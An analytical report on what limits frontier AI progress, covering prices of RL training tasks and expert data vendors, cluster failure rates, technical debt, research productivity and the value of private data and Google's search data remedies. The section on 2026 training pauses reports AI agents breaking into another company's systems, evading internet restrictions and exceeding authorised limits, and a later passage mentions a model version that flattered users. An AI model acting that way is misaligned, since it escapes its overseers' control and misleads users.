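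The table shows how much these assumptions matter. The last column shows how much more the model would have to learn from a $2,000 task than from a $200 task for the $2,000 task to be the better buy.

| Compute per task | Total cost with a $200 task | Total cost with a $2,000 task | Extra learning needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2,400 (five runs, 500,000 tokens per attempt) | $2,600 | $4,400 | 1.7 times |
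| $480 (five runs, 100,000 tokens) | $680 | $2,480 | 3.6 times |
| $96 (one run, 100,000 tokens) | $296 | $2,096 | 7.1 times |

With Mechanize's figures, the expensive task can justify its price by being less than twice as good as the cheap one, which seems plausible if the extra money pays for a reliable grader. With the lowest figure, it has to be seven times as good. These calculations don't show that expensive tasks are better, and a developer can also screen cheap ones. Running the model on a task eight times at $7.50 per attempt costs $60 and would identify many tasks that the model always passes or always fails, but it wouldn't reliably identify weak graders.

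The predicted price rise isn't visible so far. Five months after the essay, Barber and Denain's interviewees still put the usual price at $200 to $2,000, and the Chinese prices from November 2026 are no higher. However, few prices are public, and the most expensive contracts are probably the most secret.

### Selling the same data to several developers

Expert data costs a lot to make but almost nothing to copy. Inc. Russia reports gross margins of 80% to 90% on the ready-made data that Micro1 sells to several customers. ChinaTalk's *Piggybacking to the Frontier* adds that a task loses value as models improve, so vendors have a reason to sell it quickly and to many customers.

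Chinese developers have benefited from this. Forbes reported on 5 August 2026 that the six largest Chinese AI labs spend about $500 million a year with American data-labelling firms (Forbes BiH, *Isti dobavljači rade za OpenAI i Kinu*). Two entrepreneurs gave Forbes the estimate after hearing it from executives at Tencent and ByteDance, and it covers data labelling in general, with no separate figure for RL environments (EconoTimes, *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training*). ChinaTalk later named nine American vendors with Chinese customers, although its evidence was stronger for some than for others. Mercor earned only about 2% of its second-quarter revenue from China, but Osawa reports in *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows* that the company plans to open an office in Asia next year.

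Kourabi and Patel believe that environments bought from Surge played a huge part in improving two Chinese models, Kimi K2 Thinking and GLM-4.6, but they give no measurements. Mercor has published measurements for a version of another Chinese model, Alibaba's Qwen3.5. According to EconoTimes, Mercor's specialists wrote 1,928 tasks to train it, and its success rate on 480 separate tasks rose from 16.1% to 27.3%. At the usual prices, the training tasks would cost between $0.4 million and $3.9 million. This is a large gain for the money, but Mercor was testing its own product.

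Chinese labs can buy expert data from the same vendors as OpenAI and Anthropic, while American export controls restrict their access to the best chips. An article in Lawfare argues for banning these data sales on the grounds that high-quality data is the scarcest input to AI training, but that seems doubtful, at least for Chinese labs.

### Data spending compared with compute spending

Barber and Denain cite a projection that OpenAI will spend about $19 billion on compute for research and development in 2026, roughly double the 2025 figure. The $1 billion that Anthropic discussed is about 5% of the 2026 figure. It would be a larger share of Anthropic's own compute spending, since Anthropic is smaller than OpenAI. For a rough industry-wide comparison, the four vendors in the revenue table together bill about $4.5 billion to $5 billion a year, about a quarter of OpenAI's projected spending.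 That total excludes what developers spend on their own data teams, which OpenAI and xAI are expanding.

The ratio does show that developers can afford more data. OpenAI could buy another $1 billion of expert data by cutting its compute spending by about 5%. If this would clearly improve its models, OpenAI would probably have done it already. Perhaps extra tasks aren't worth more than the compute they would replace, or perhaps OpenAI can't find enough good tasks to buy. A ratio of 5% is consistent with both explanations.

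The interviews give some support to the idea that good tasks are hard to buy, even though poor ones are plentiful. One lab researcher complained of a "large amount of useless bad environments", and the founder whose revenue depended on making good tasks faster had plenty of buyers. 硅星人Pro also reports that Chinese buyers now calculate the return on their purchases and blacklist vendors whose data turns out to be a mess.

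However, the shortage doesn't seem to have stopped developers from buying much more data. Mercor's annualised revenue doubled in the four months to June, while OpenAI's compute spending was on course to double in a year. Kourabi and Patel count more than 35 companies selling RL environments, and they think Anthropic works with over a dozen of them, partly to push down prices. Inc. Russia, citing TechCrunch's account of Micro1, reports that some researchers think spending on data could one day match spending on compute. If it does, developers will be buying far more expert data, but each further improvement may also cost more.

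Some developers have better evidence than any of these prices. Chinese labs have started to run ablations, training a model with and without a particular dataset and comparing the results. A developer that also tried spending the same money on compute would know whether expert data was holding it back.

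## Training reports and productivity studies on system complexity

Complexity has no market price, so the evidence comes from developers' accounts of their training runs and from studies of how much research each advance takes. People use the word for three problems: large computer clusters break down more often than small ones, the software around a model gets harder to change without breaking something, and each advance may take more researchers than the one before.

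### Hardware that fails

In most large training runs, each chip processes its share of the text, then all the chips exchange results and update the model together. If one chip fails, the whole run can stop, and the developer has to restart it from the last saved copy of the model.

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's report on its own models, gives a detailed count of these stops. Pretraining of the largest Llama 3 model stopped 466 times in 54 days. Meta had planned 47 of the stops, mostly for maintenance, and about 78% of the 419 unexpected ones came from confirmed or suspected hardware faults. Meta still spent more than 90% of the time on useful training, because software handled nearly all the restarts and engineers had to do significant work on only three.

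The training run used 16,384 graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do the calculation, according to *MoFa* (2025). It stopped unexpectedly every 3.1 hours on average. If each chip failed at the same rate, a run with 100,000 GPUs would stop about every 30 minutes.

Meta's own estimate for a cluster of that size is worse, at one failure every 18 minutes (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026, *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*). A Meta job on about 32,000 GPUs, more recent than the Llama 3 run, had 2.3 interruptions a day per 1,000 servers. The Llama 3 run had 3.8, assuming the usual eight GPUs per server, so the rate had fallen by about 40%. At the newer rate, 100,000 GPUs would fail only every 50 minutes. The 18-minute estimate implies that servers in the larger cluster fail almost three times as often as those in the 32,000-GPU job, and it's not obvious why.

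The time a restart takes matters as much as the failure rate. At 100,000 GPUs it takes up to 10 minutes, even after a lot of work to shorten it. Reconnecting the chips alone takes about 200 seconds, compared with 17 seconds at 16,000 GPUs. A failure every 18 minutes then leaves 8 minutes for training, or 44% of the time. The same sum for other cases gives:

| Time between failures | Useful time with a 10-minute stall | Useful time with a 3-minute stall |
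|---|---|---|
| 18 minutes | 44% | 83% |
| 30 minutes | 67% | 90% |
| 50 minutes | 80% | 94% |

Salpekar and colleagues cut the stall to about 3 minutes by dividing the cluster into 10 to 20 groups, each with thousands of GPUs and its own copy of the model. When a chip fails, only its group restarts while the others keep training. The recovering group copies the current model from a healthy group and skips one update, after which all the groups have the same model again. The team reports 80% useful time, slightly below the figure in the table, probably because fewer GPUs are training while a group recovers. The team measured the stall in a single experiment on 98,000 GPUs, but had to extrapolate from runs on 256 GPUs to check that the method doesn't harm the finished model.

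Developers can also find some problems before the chips arrive. Meta built a tool that simulates a huge training run on ordinary processors. Its engineers used it to find that the groups would take 9 seconds to agree on which of them were healthy, nearly half the length of a normal training step. They had cut this to 0.7 seconds by the time the real cluster was ready.

ByteDance has also kept failures under control, at a smaller scale. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025) reports 38,236 explicit failures and 5,948 implicit ones in three months, but up to 97% useful time on a three-month job with 9,600 GPUs. Much larger clusters may need protection that uses more compute. *SPARe* (Lee, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving the same pieces of training data to several groups, so that nothing is lost if one group fails. In simulations with up to 600,000 GPUs, this finished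 training 40% to 50% sooner than ordinary replication. But it takes two to three times as much calculation as training without duplication, so at least half of the compute would go to protecting against failures.

Faults that don't stop the run take up more of engineers' time. In silent data corruption, a chip produces a wrong number without reporting an error. *LLM-PRISM* (2026) cites Google's estimate that this happened every week or two while it was training Gemini. On Meta's 32,000-GPU job, this and other numerical errors caused 37 interruptions. All 37 came from seven servers, but finding the causes took several hours to several days. In one case, 32 neighbouring parameters out of 2 trillion suddenly jumped by more than 10 million.

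So far, hardware failures have made large runs more expensive without preventing them. If pretraining compute grows fourfold a year, as Kim and colleagues say, a fall in useful time from 96% to 80% offsets less than two months of growth. A fall to 44% would offset about seven months. This loss occurs once for each increase in cluster size, although each increase also needs new engineering.

### Software that is hard to change

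Software engineers call the extra work that quick fixes cause later "technical debt". Sculley, Holt and colleagues at Google (2015) argued in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* that machine learning systems are especially prone to it. They had found that these systems are quick to build but expensive to maintain.

The main reason is that a model mixes its inputs together, so changing one input may make the model rely more or less on all the others. Sculley and colleagues called this "Changing Anything Changes Everything" and thought it also applied to training settings and the choice of data. Suppose one team builds a model, and a second team trains another model to correct the first one's mistakes. If the first team then fixes some of those mistakes, the second model will go on correcting errors that no longer exist, and the whole system may get worse. With several layers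 of corrections, improving any one part can harm the whole, which the researchers call an "improvement deadlock".

"Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems" suggests that a mature machine learning system might be at most 5% machine learning code and at least 95% code that moves data in and out. Engineers also leave old experiments in the code, which can be dangerous. The trading firm Knight Capital lost $465 million in 45 minutes, apparently because of obsolete experimental code.

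This account comes from experienced engineers and does not measure how much technical debt slows a team down. It also describes an older kind of system, in which engineers chose the inputs by hand and ran many separate models. Language models learn directly from text, which removes some of these problems, but post-training brings others back. Meta post-trained Llama 3 in six rounds, each with new human preference data and new synthetic data from the latest models, so a mistake in one round could affect the data for the next.

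### OpenAI's account of training GPT-4.5

OpenAI released GPT-4.5, which press reports had called Orion, in February 2025. Members of the team later discussed the project in a video. Deciphr AI's *Pre-Training GPT-4.5*, which consists of machine-written notes, and *GPT 4.5*, a page of annotated quotations, both reproduce parts of it.

The project began about two years before the release and aimed for a model ten times smarter than GPT-4. It took hundreds of people and almost all of OpenAI's effort. No single cluster had enough chips, so OpenAI had to train across several, which its GPT-4 training software couldn't do. Amin Tootoonchian, the company's chief system architect, said that even the new software was "at the edge of what we could keep up with". For the next tenfold increase, he most wanted better fault tolerance, which Meta's engineers were working on.

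OpenAI started the run with known, unsolved problems. At one point the projected finish was about two years away, but it moved much closer after engineers fixed some of those problems. Failures were common at first because the chips were new, then became much rarer. New chips might also explain why Meta expects so many failures in its largest cluster.

One fault crashed the run once every hundred or thousand steps, rarely enough that the team could have ignored it. When the team voted on the likely cause, the actual cause got the fewest votes. It was a bug in the summation function of PyTorch, a widely used software package for training neural networks, in a code path that few other users reach. Fixing it removed several problems that had seemed unrelated.

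These stories support the view that complexity slows work at the frontier. But Alex Paino, one of the researchers, estimated in the same video that perhaps five to ten people could now train a GPT-4-level model from scratch. Much of the difficulty seems to come from doing something for the first time. Later teams can reuse the tools and knowledge and work on new problems.

The team didn't describe complexity as the main limit on better models. One member said that compute had limited research up to GPT-4, but that some research from GPT-4.5 onwards was "much more data bound". The team expected the next gains to come from many improvements of 10% or 20% in how much a model learns from its data. This is some of the most direct testimony that a shortage of text can limit progress at a leading developer. It applies to pretraining and dates from early 2025, before much of the work had shifted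 to RL.

### Do advances take more researchers?

Economists have measured this in other fields. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, start from a simple identity:

growth rate = research productivity × number of researchers

If a technology improves by the same percentage each year while the number of researchers rises, each researcher contributes less to that improvement. The number of transistors on a chip grew by about 35% a year for nearly half a century. By the time of the study, sustaining that growth took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s, so research productivity had fallen by about 6.8% a year. Research productivity fell by about 5% a year for crop yields and by around 10% a year for the average company in the sample. For the American economy as a whole, it had fallen by a factor of 41 since the 1930s.

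Chips kept improving at a steady rate because companies kept hiring more researchers, so the complexity brake would visibly slow progress only if research effort stopped growing fast enough to offset it. If research productivity in AI fell by 10% a year, effort would have to grow by 11% a year to compensate. OpenAI's spending on research compute is projected to roughly double in 2026. If compute counts fully as research effort, that would offset even a halving of productivity.

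The estimates of returns to AI software research that Epoch AI collected are too uncertain to show how fast the work is getting harder. *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion* (2026) examines the research literature. Each breakthrough, from the 2012 image-recognition network AlexNet to large language models, increased the number of ideas the field could support, but researchers then used those ideas up faster than before. More than half of the researchers who changed topic moved into AI, and reviewers' confidence in their own judgements fell by a full point on a five-point scale. The paper's explanation is that thousands of researchers who follow the same approach don't explore thousands of different directions. This is good evidence of crowding in published work but weaker evidence about frontier models, because the companies that train them publish only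 some of their research, and models can improve quickly even if new papers contain fewer new ideas.

There is little systematic evidence on the size of frontier teams. *Constructing BERT Models* (2026) examined descendants of BERT, a Google language model from 2018. Between the earliest and latest generations, the average number of authors rose by only 0.31 and their average research experience by 1.22 years. But these are mostly small projects that adapt an existing model. OpenAI's author lists grew much faster, from six people for GPT-2 in 2019 to 31 for GPT-3 in 2020, and hundreds of people worked on GPT-4.5. Author lists depend partly on who a company chooses to credit, and a larger team may reflect a larger budget as well as harder problems.

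Even an accurate count of the people involved would now leave out much of the effort. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) points out that an improvement can take more and more machine work but less and less human work. If human time was the limit, progress then speeds up, even though each advance takes more work in total.

### How much of the work AI now does

Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, it said that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. People still supervise this work. Both figures come from Anthropic, and its own models produced the ratings behind the 26%.

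The share of code that AI writes is a poor measure of how much faster research goes, because researchers do many things besides writing code. If AI makes a fraction p of the work s times as fast, the whole job speeds up by

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

If coding takes 30% of a research team's time and AI makes it five times as fast, the team works only about 1.3 times as fast overall. Even if AI made coding instant, the team would work only about 1.4 times as fast. Faster coding alone could double the team's speed only if coding took at least half of its time. Otherwise, running experiments, waiting for results and deciding what to try next would also have to speed up.

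Anthropic reported in its system card for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, that it had found no sustained twofold acceleration in its AI progress. The same month, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But people still set the priorities, and Help Net Security reported that more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours had needed human intervention.

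Independent studies give reasons to be careful with companies' own figures. In a 2025 randomised trial by the evaluation group METR, 16 experienced programmers could use AI tools on some of their tasks but not on others. They took 19% longer with the tools but believed they had been about 20% faster. The tools were much weaker than today's, and METR has since said that programmers are probably faster with newer ones. But the programmers' misjudgement of their own speed is still a good reason not to rely on self-reports.

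More recent evidence suggests that not all of the extra code becomes useful products. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no matching rise in downloads, according to an MIT Sloan article of September 2026. Reviewing, testing and choosing what to build may now take up the time that coding used to. Software for the public differs from the code in an AI laboratory, though, where researchers use the tools they write and can start using a rough one the same day.

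AI seems weaker at research judgement than at engineering. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind two unpublished research papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' authors rejected both results. Two cases can't establish how often this happens, but they suggest that AI helps most with the engineering that makes large systems slow to change, and less with choosing what to investigate.

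If that is right, complexity is slowing AI development less than it would without these tools. No developer has published a comparison of similar projects with and without AI help, which would settle the question.

### The training pauses of 2026

In 2026 developers also delayed training because they couldn't be sure of controlling their models. OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and in August OpenAI said it had paused some of its RL training for two weeks. It kept its largest planned RL run on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra*. Anthropic reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had paused its higher-risk RL environments for several weeks.

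OpenAI paused work again after an agent in a training run got around restrictions on its internet access on 20 September. The company stopped all other training, evaluation and use of its most capable models that involved tools, the Press Trust of India reported. It also shelved the October release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests, according to Reuters.

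These delays came from the difficulty of containing capable agents, which more data or chips wouldn't have solved. OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident it had additional safeguards, and the pause still appeared to be in force in early October. The delays didn't stop the whole field, since Google announced a new frontier model, Gemini 4 Argon, on 30 September.

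## Do large firms' private data give them a lead?

The training pauses of 2026 fell on some of the most advanced developers, whereas a shortage of private data would fall on everyone else.

### Why firms hoard data that costs nothing to share

Firms can train on the same private records without using them up, a property economists call nonrivalry. Jones and Tonetti (2020) point out in *Nonrivalry and the Economics of Data* that society can gain a lot when many firms use the same data. But a firm that sells its data may help a competitor take its place, so it may prefer to keep the data to itself.

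Their 2019 working paper contains a numerical example in which each firm's output is

Y = D^η × L

L is the firm's labour, and D is the data it can use, from its own customers and from other firms. η sets how strongly output depends on data. Jones and Tonetti chose 0.06, so doubling a firm's data raises its output by about 4%. They assumed that a firm that sold all its data would face a 20% risk each year of losing its market to a rival. They also assumed that people dislike having their data passed around, so sharing all of it isn't the best outcome.

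| Who controls the data | Share that other firms get to use | Welfare (best outcome = 100) |
|---|---|---|
| A planner who wants the best outcome | 56% | 100 |
| Consumers | 49% | 99.5 |
| Firms | 13% | 92.5 |
| Firms, with sales banned | 0% | 39.6 |

A welfare score of 92.5 means that people are as well off as they would be in the best outcome if they consumed 7.5% less. The ban scores so low mainly because it leaves each firm learning only from its own customers, however large the economy grows.

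These figures from Jones and Tonetti are illustrative, and the result for firms depends on how much they fear being replaced. When the risk of replacement is very small, firms sell even more data than the planner would.

### The loop from users to data to a better product

A firm's private data gives it a lasting lead only if the data keeps improving its product. The usual argument is that more users produce more data, which improves the product, which then attracts still more users.

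Suppose that 1% more users improves the product by a%, and that a 1% better product attracts b% more users. Each gain in users then leads to a further gain a × b times as large. If a × b is 0.1, an initial gain of 10% grows to about 11.1% and stops there. If a × b is above 1, each gain is larger than the last and one firm ends up with nearly the whole market, which economists call tipping.

*How Important Are User-Generated Data for Search Result Quality?* (Klein, Kurmangaliyeva and colleagues, 2025) draws on a theory of how a lead in user data could slow a whole field. In this theory, user data makes each improvement cheaper, so a challenger with a better idea would have to spend more to develop it than the leader would spend to copy it. Investors foresee this and don't fund the challenger, and the leader then has little reason to improve either.

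Diminishing returns weaken the link between more data and a better product. If the product improves with the logarithm of the amount of data, each tenfold increase in data improves it by the same amount. A leader with ten times a rival's data is then ahead by only that amount, however large the market is.

### Measured returns in search and retail

Researchers have studied search engines most closely, because every click records which result the user preferred. In April 2020, Klein and colleagues worked with Cliqz, a small German search engine. They chose 5,000 queries, from very common to very rare. Cliqz answered each one 12 times, using the same algorithm but a different share of its past click data, from 0.1% to all of it. Nearly 600 people then rated a sample of the results without knowing which search engine had produced them.

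For popular queries, quality stopped improving once Cliqz used about 20% of its data, and its results were about as good as Google's. For rare queries, which people typed about once a week, quality was much lower and was still rising when Cliqz used all its data. Rare queries made up 74% of the traffic. The experiment couldn't show whether Cliqz would have matched Google with more data, and the company announced its closure soon afterwards.

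Bing is much larger than Cliqz and seems to have less to gain from more data. In *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2026) followed 43,991 search terms that were new to Bing and measured how often people clicked the top result as the number of searches grew. They counted only changes caused by Bing putting a different result first, since the people searching for a term may also change over time. The click rate rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of searches. By this estimate, Google's data would raise the share of Bing searches in which people click the top result from 23.5% to 24.8%.

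Earlier studies of search logs found gains of similar size. *Scale Effects in Web Search* (2017) reports an improvement of about 2 percentage points between 300 and 1,900 searches, compared with 1.5 on the curve from Allcott and colleagues. Schaefer and Sapi (2023) found an improvement of 3 to 5 points between 1 and 5,000 searches, compared with 6.1 on the same curve.

Allcott and colleagues also tested the second link, whether better results attract users. They recruited 2,354 people who searched on desktop computers and paid some of them to switch to Bing for two weeks. For part of this group, a browser extension reversed the order of Bing's results. Bing's share fell by 3.4 percentage points. This could be due to chance, but the data are also consistent with a fall of up to 9 points.

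Because both links are so weak, sharing Google's data with Bing did not change Google's simulated share of 88.9%. Making Bing the default on every browser would cut Google's share by 39 percentage points. A third of the Google users who accepted $10 to try Bing chose to keep using it, so part of Google's lead seems to come from people never having tried Bing.

The researchers call the data-sharing result more speculative than the rest because it extrapolates from new search terms and requires strong assumptions. Microsoft supplied the Bing logs, three of the five authors used to work at Microsoft Research, and a fourth has consulted for Google. The result is relevant to a current dispute, since an American court has ordered Google to share some of its search data.

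A follower can also collect data of its own. In *Trade-Offs in Leveraging External Data Capabilities*, Lei, Chen and Sen (2026) ran an experiment at a Chinese app whose search box mixed the market leader's suggestions with its own. For 108 days they removed the leader's suggestions for a random group among 2.3 million users. This reduced clicks on suggestions by 8% to 9% in the first three weeks, but by only 3.6% to 4.5% in the last few weeks, as the app's own data accumulated. Lei and colleagues think relying on the leader had slowed this accumulation.

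Bajari, Chernozhukov and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Big Data on Firm Performance*, studied sales forecasts at Amazon. In theory, one part of the forecast error should shrink with the square root of the number of products, and another with the square root of the length of each product's sales history, so quadrupling either would halve its part of the error. In practice, forecasts improved with longer histories but hardly at all with more products. A smaller shop with fewer products but equally long records might therefore forecast about as well as Amazon.

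In image recognition, which is closer to modern AI, the gains from more data are small but continue for longer. Jones and Tonetti fitted published results on up to 300 million pictures. On average, halving the number of pictures raised the error rate by about 6%, and the gains showed no sign of levelling off in the largest study. At that rate, a developer with a tenth of the pictures would make about 21% more errors.

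### Platform owners and newcomers in AI

Brookings' *What should be done about the growing influence of industry in AI* argues that Microsoft, Google and other giants have an edge in training large models because their users supply data that universities and smaller firms can't match. Its example is the vast number of messages people send on WhatsApp. But most of its evidence compares industry with universities, which also lacked computing power. In 2021, image-recognition models from industry were on average 29 times larger than those from universities.

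If data from a large platform were decisive, Google and Meta should be ahead of OpenAI and Anthropic. Google owns the leading search engine, YouTube and Android, and Meta owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. OpenAI and Anthropic had no consumer products when they started.

Large technology firms with private data, such as Google and Meta, aren't in the lead, at least on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines scores from many tests. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra tied for first with 53 points on 7 September 2026, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58 at the end of the month. Google is close enough to lead at times, as it did with Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025. It restricted access to its newest model, Gemini 4 Argon, at first. Meta was behind the leaders on both September dates.

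Meta's Llama models allow a rough comparison of training with and without user data. According to their model cards, the summaries that developers publish with their models, Meta trained Llama 3 without user data and Llama 4 partly on public Facebook and Instagram posts and people's conversations with its AI assistant. Llama 4 was disappointing, and TechCrunch reported in April 2025 that the released version of one Llama 4 model, Maverick, ranked 32nd on LMArena, where people compare chatbots' answers. Meta also changed the network design and much else, so the user data may still have helped, but it didn't give Meta a lead.

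In October 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, trailed the best closed models by about three months on average. That lag reflects everything closed developers keep to themselves, including methods and chips as well as data. It probably understates the value of private data, though, because developers of open models can train on closed models' answers and so benefit from data they have never seen.

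Owning a platform doesn't seem to matter much among open-weight developers either. In September 2026 Xiaomi, which sells phones and runs the software on them, cited an index score of 46.3 for its best open model. In the same comparison, Zhipu AI's GLM-5.3 scored 45 and Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored 44. Zhipu and Moonshot both started out as AI developers.

Differences in money, computing power and talent make it hard to isolate the effect of data in these comparisons. OpenAI got much of its funding and computing power from Microsoft, and Anthropic from Amazon and Google, so both newcomers had a large platform's money behind them even though they lacked its users. Researchers at Google invented the transformer, and OpenAI built ChatGPT on it. Google's data may have given it a large advantage that OpenAI's earlier bet on large language models outweighed. Developers can also license some of the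 data they don't own.

The newcomers now have user-interaction data too. OpenAI said in October 2025 that ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users. Unlike search logs, their conversations contain whole tasks, often with a complaint when the answer is wrong. But the newcomers can't have caught up because of these conversations. OpenAI finished pretraining GPT-4 in August 2022, three months before it released ChatGPT. Anthropic began training on consumers' chats by default only in the second half of 2025, when its models were already among the best.

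It is less clear whether chatbots' own data will now create a strong feedback loop. Cursor, which makes a code editor, trains the model that suggests edits on whether users accept them. In September 2025 the company reported that a new version made 21% fewer suggestions and that users accepted them 28% more often. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew a version of GPT-4o that flattered users. It later said that an added training signal, based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, had contributed to the problem. Accepting an edit is a fairly good sign that it was useful, but people may approve of an answer because it agrees with them.

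### Meta and Scale AI

Fear of competitors affects buyers of data as well as sellers. In June 2025 Meta paid about $14.3 billion for 49% of the data vendor Scale AI and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to lead Meta's new AI laboratory. Reuters reported that Google, Scale's largest customer, was preparing to leave, although it had planned to spend about $200 million there that year. Bloomberg reported that OpenAI was also winding down its work with Scale and had begun before the deal.

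Scale's customers had good reason to worry, because the tasks a developer orders reveal what it wants its next model to learn. In July, Scale laid off 14% of its staff.

The deal gave Meta a stake in Scale but no control over the people who label the data, who could also work for other vendors. TechCrunch reported in August 2025 that Meta's new laboratory was also buying from Surge AI and Mercor, and that some of its researchers thought Scale's data was of lower quality, which Meta disputed. It therefore seems hard for one firm to get exclusive control of labelled data. Click records are easier to keep exclusive because the company that collects them never has to share them.

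### Will other businesses sell their records?

Developers who want models to do more kinds of office work may need records held by banks, law firms and manufacturers. Most such companies refuse to share them. Forethought notes that AI companies currently win business customers by promising never to train on their data. Many firms' private records are their main advantage over competitors, who could also use an AI system trained on those records.

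Forethought still expects many of these companies to sell their data. An AI system trained on many companies' data could create far more value than any of them could alone, so the AI company could pay a seller more than the seller's total expected future profits, perhaps in shares. On this account, such sales are rare now because today's AI doesn't create enough extra value to justify the price.

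Companies might not sell their data even when everyone stands to gain. Forethought gives an example with three companies that supply the sandwich industry. Bread Corp, Butter Corp and Cheese Corp each earn $1 a year, or $3 in total. If two sell their data to an AI company, industry profits rise to $5. But the third then owns the only data the AI company lacks and can demand $4 of that. The two sellers end up with $1 between them, down from $2, so no pair wants to sell first.

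If all three sell, profits reach $9, or $3 each, but any one of them could get $4 by refusing to sell. Persuading all three to sell would therefore take $12, but there is only $9 to share.

The result depends on the holdout being able to take $4. If it could get no more than $3, an equal split would be stable. The AI company could also make an offer that lapses unless all three accept. A company that refused would then keep its original $1 instead of getting $3. Forethought isn't sure how realistic the example is. It also mentions simpler obstacles, such as chief executives who overvalue their data or want to keep running their own companies.

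Forethought puts more weight on exclusive deals, in which the AI company trains a version of its model on one customer's records for that customer's use alone. The customer keeps its advantage, and the training can run on the customer's own computers. But each version then learns from only one company's records. The same happens in Jones and Tonetti's example when data sales are banned, which was by far the worst outcome. A model already trained on a lot of other data would lose less than the firms in the example, but Forethought accepts that learning would be slower than with pooled data.

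Developers can sometimes get useful training data without going through the firms that hold private data. OpenAI reportedly paid more than 100 former investment bankers about $150 an hour to build financial models as training data, in an effort called Project Mercury. The bankers could supply their methods without handing over any bank's files. Hiring experts works for skills that people remember, but not for years of transactions or machine readings.

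Forethought expects that once one company in a competitive industry adopts AI, its rivals will have to stop resisting and follow. It guesses that AI could learn to do most of the work in those industries within a year of a software intelligence explosion. Staff who fear losing their jobs could delay this, and so could companies that don't trust the AI developer to keep the deal exclusive. Monopolies and public bodies face much less competitive pressure, so their records could stay closed for longer.

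## Laws, court orders and licences that open or close access to data

Companies rarely tell outsiders what their private data is worth, but a court can make them produce the records. In the American case over Google's search monopoly, Judge Amit Mehta found in 2024 that Google collects as much user data in 13 months as Microsoft's Bing does in more than 17 years. But in September 2025 he found that RankEmbed, one of Google's newer ranking models, was trained on a hundredth of the data used for earlier models and produced better results.

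Judge Mehta had to decide whether Google had broken competition law and how to restore competition, not whether AI improves more slowly because Google keeps its records to itself. American courts also resolve doubts about the remedy in the government's favour once it has proved a violation, and Mehta explains in the US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025) that he did so here. His order to share data is therefore weak evidence of how much the data matters.

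### The Google search remedies

Sources disagree about the date of the judgment. The National Taxpayers Union, an American advocacy group, places it in September 2025. Mehta did publish an opinion on 2 September setting out the remedies he would accept, but the two sides then argued over the details. He entered the US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Final Judgment* (2025) on 5 December 2025, and only that document binds Google. It took effect 60 days later, on 3 February 2026, and lasts six years. (The trade publication PPC Land gives 180 days, which is wrong.)

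Google has to share two kinds of data with rivals, at marginal cost:

- **Index data.** For each web page in its index, Google must supply the address, any duplicates, the dates it first saw and last crawled the page, a spam score and a device flag. The list doesn't include the page's text, so a rival learns which pages exist but still has to crawl them.
- **User data.** Google must supply the American user data behind RankEmbed and behind Glue, a statistical model built from people's queries and their responses to the results. It has to do this at least twice, and the court will set the exact number. Rivals will therefore get occasional snapshots and not a continuous supply.

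Google doesn't have to share its algorithms, ranking signals or post-trained language models. Mehta also left advertising data out of the data-sharing order, because the government hadn't shown how sharing it would increase competition. He refused to make Google sell its Chrome browser or to ban the company from paying others to promote its search engine. The Knight-Georgetown Institute, a research centre, worries that he narrowed the data-sharing so much that it may not work. The institute estimates that Google's index is at least ten times the size of its nearest rival's.

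To qualify, a company must meet security standards, accept regular audits, pose no risk to American national security and show that it plans to invest in competing with Google. It must prove this again every year. Chatbot makers can qualify, and Mehta named OpenAI, Microsoft and DuckDuckGo as companies that would have no trouble renewing. Recipients may use the data only to serve people through a search engine, search advertising or a generative AI product. That seems to let OpenAI use it to improve ChatGPT, but the judgment doesn't mention training a general model, so a lot depends on the licence, which the government still has to draft.

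Rivals may also show Google's own results for up to 40% of their American queries in the first year, and for a falling share over the next four. This covers only queries typed by people, not searches that an AI agent makes for itself. *DOJ Experts Back AI Cos. Getting Syndicated Google Results* (Koenig, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the committee of experts that oversees the remedies told the court that AI companies could receive these results while Google blocked "grounding". Grounding means giving a model search results to base its answer on, which is the main use a chatbot would have for them.

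Google asked the courts to suspend the data-sharing during its appeal, but was refused in May 2026. Both sides are appealing. The government wants to stop Google sharing its advertising revenue with Apple and others (MediaPost, 2026, *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court*), while Google wants the whole verdict overturned. They have jointly asked for a hearing as soon as 9 December (Koenig, 2026, *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*). The remedies are barely under way. At a hearing on 30 October, nearly eleven months after the judgment, Mehta expressed concern that preparations were still taking so long (Koenig, 2026, *Google Search Judge 'Increasingly Concerned' By Fix Delays*).

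### The European order to share search data

The European Union's Digital Markets Act already required Google to share anonymised search data from March 2024. Google's first offer attracted one customer, which bought only a small sample. PPC Land, which read most of the European Commission's 300-page decision, attributes the low demand to Google's rule for releasing queries. Google included a query only if at least 30 signed-in users had typed exactly the same words in the previous 13 months. That rule removed 90% to 100% of unique queries, including most of the rare ones that small search engines seldom see and answer worst.

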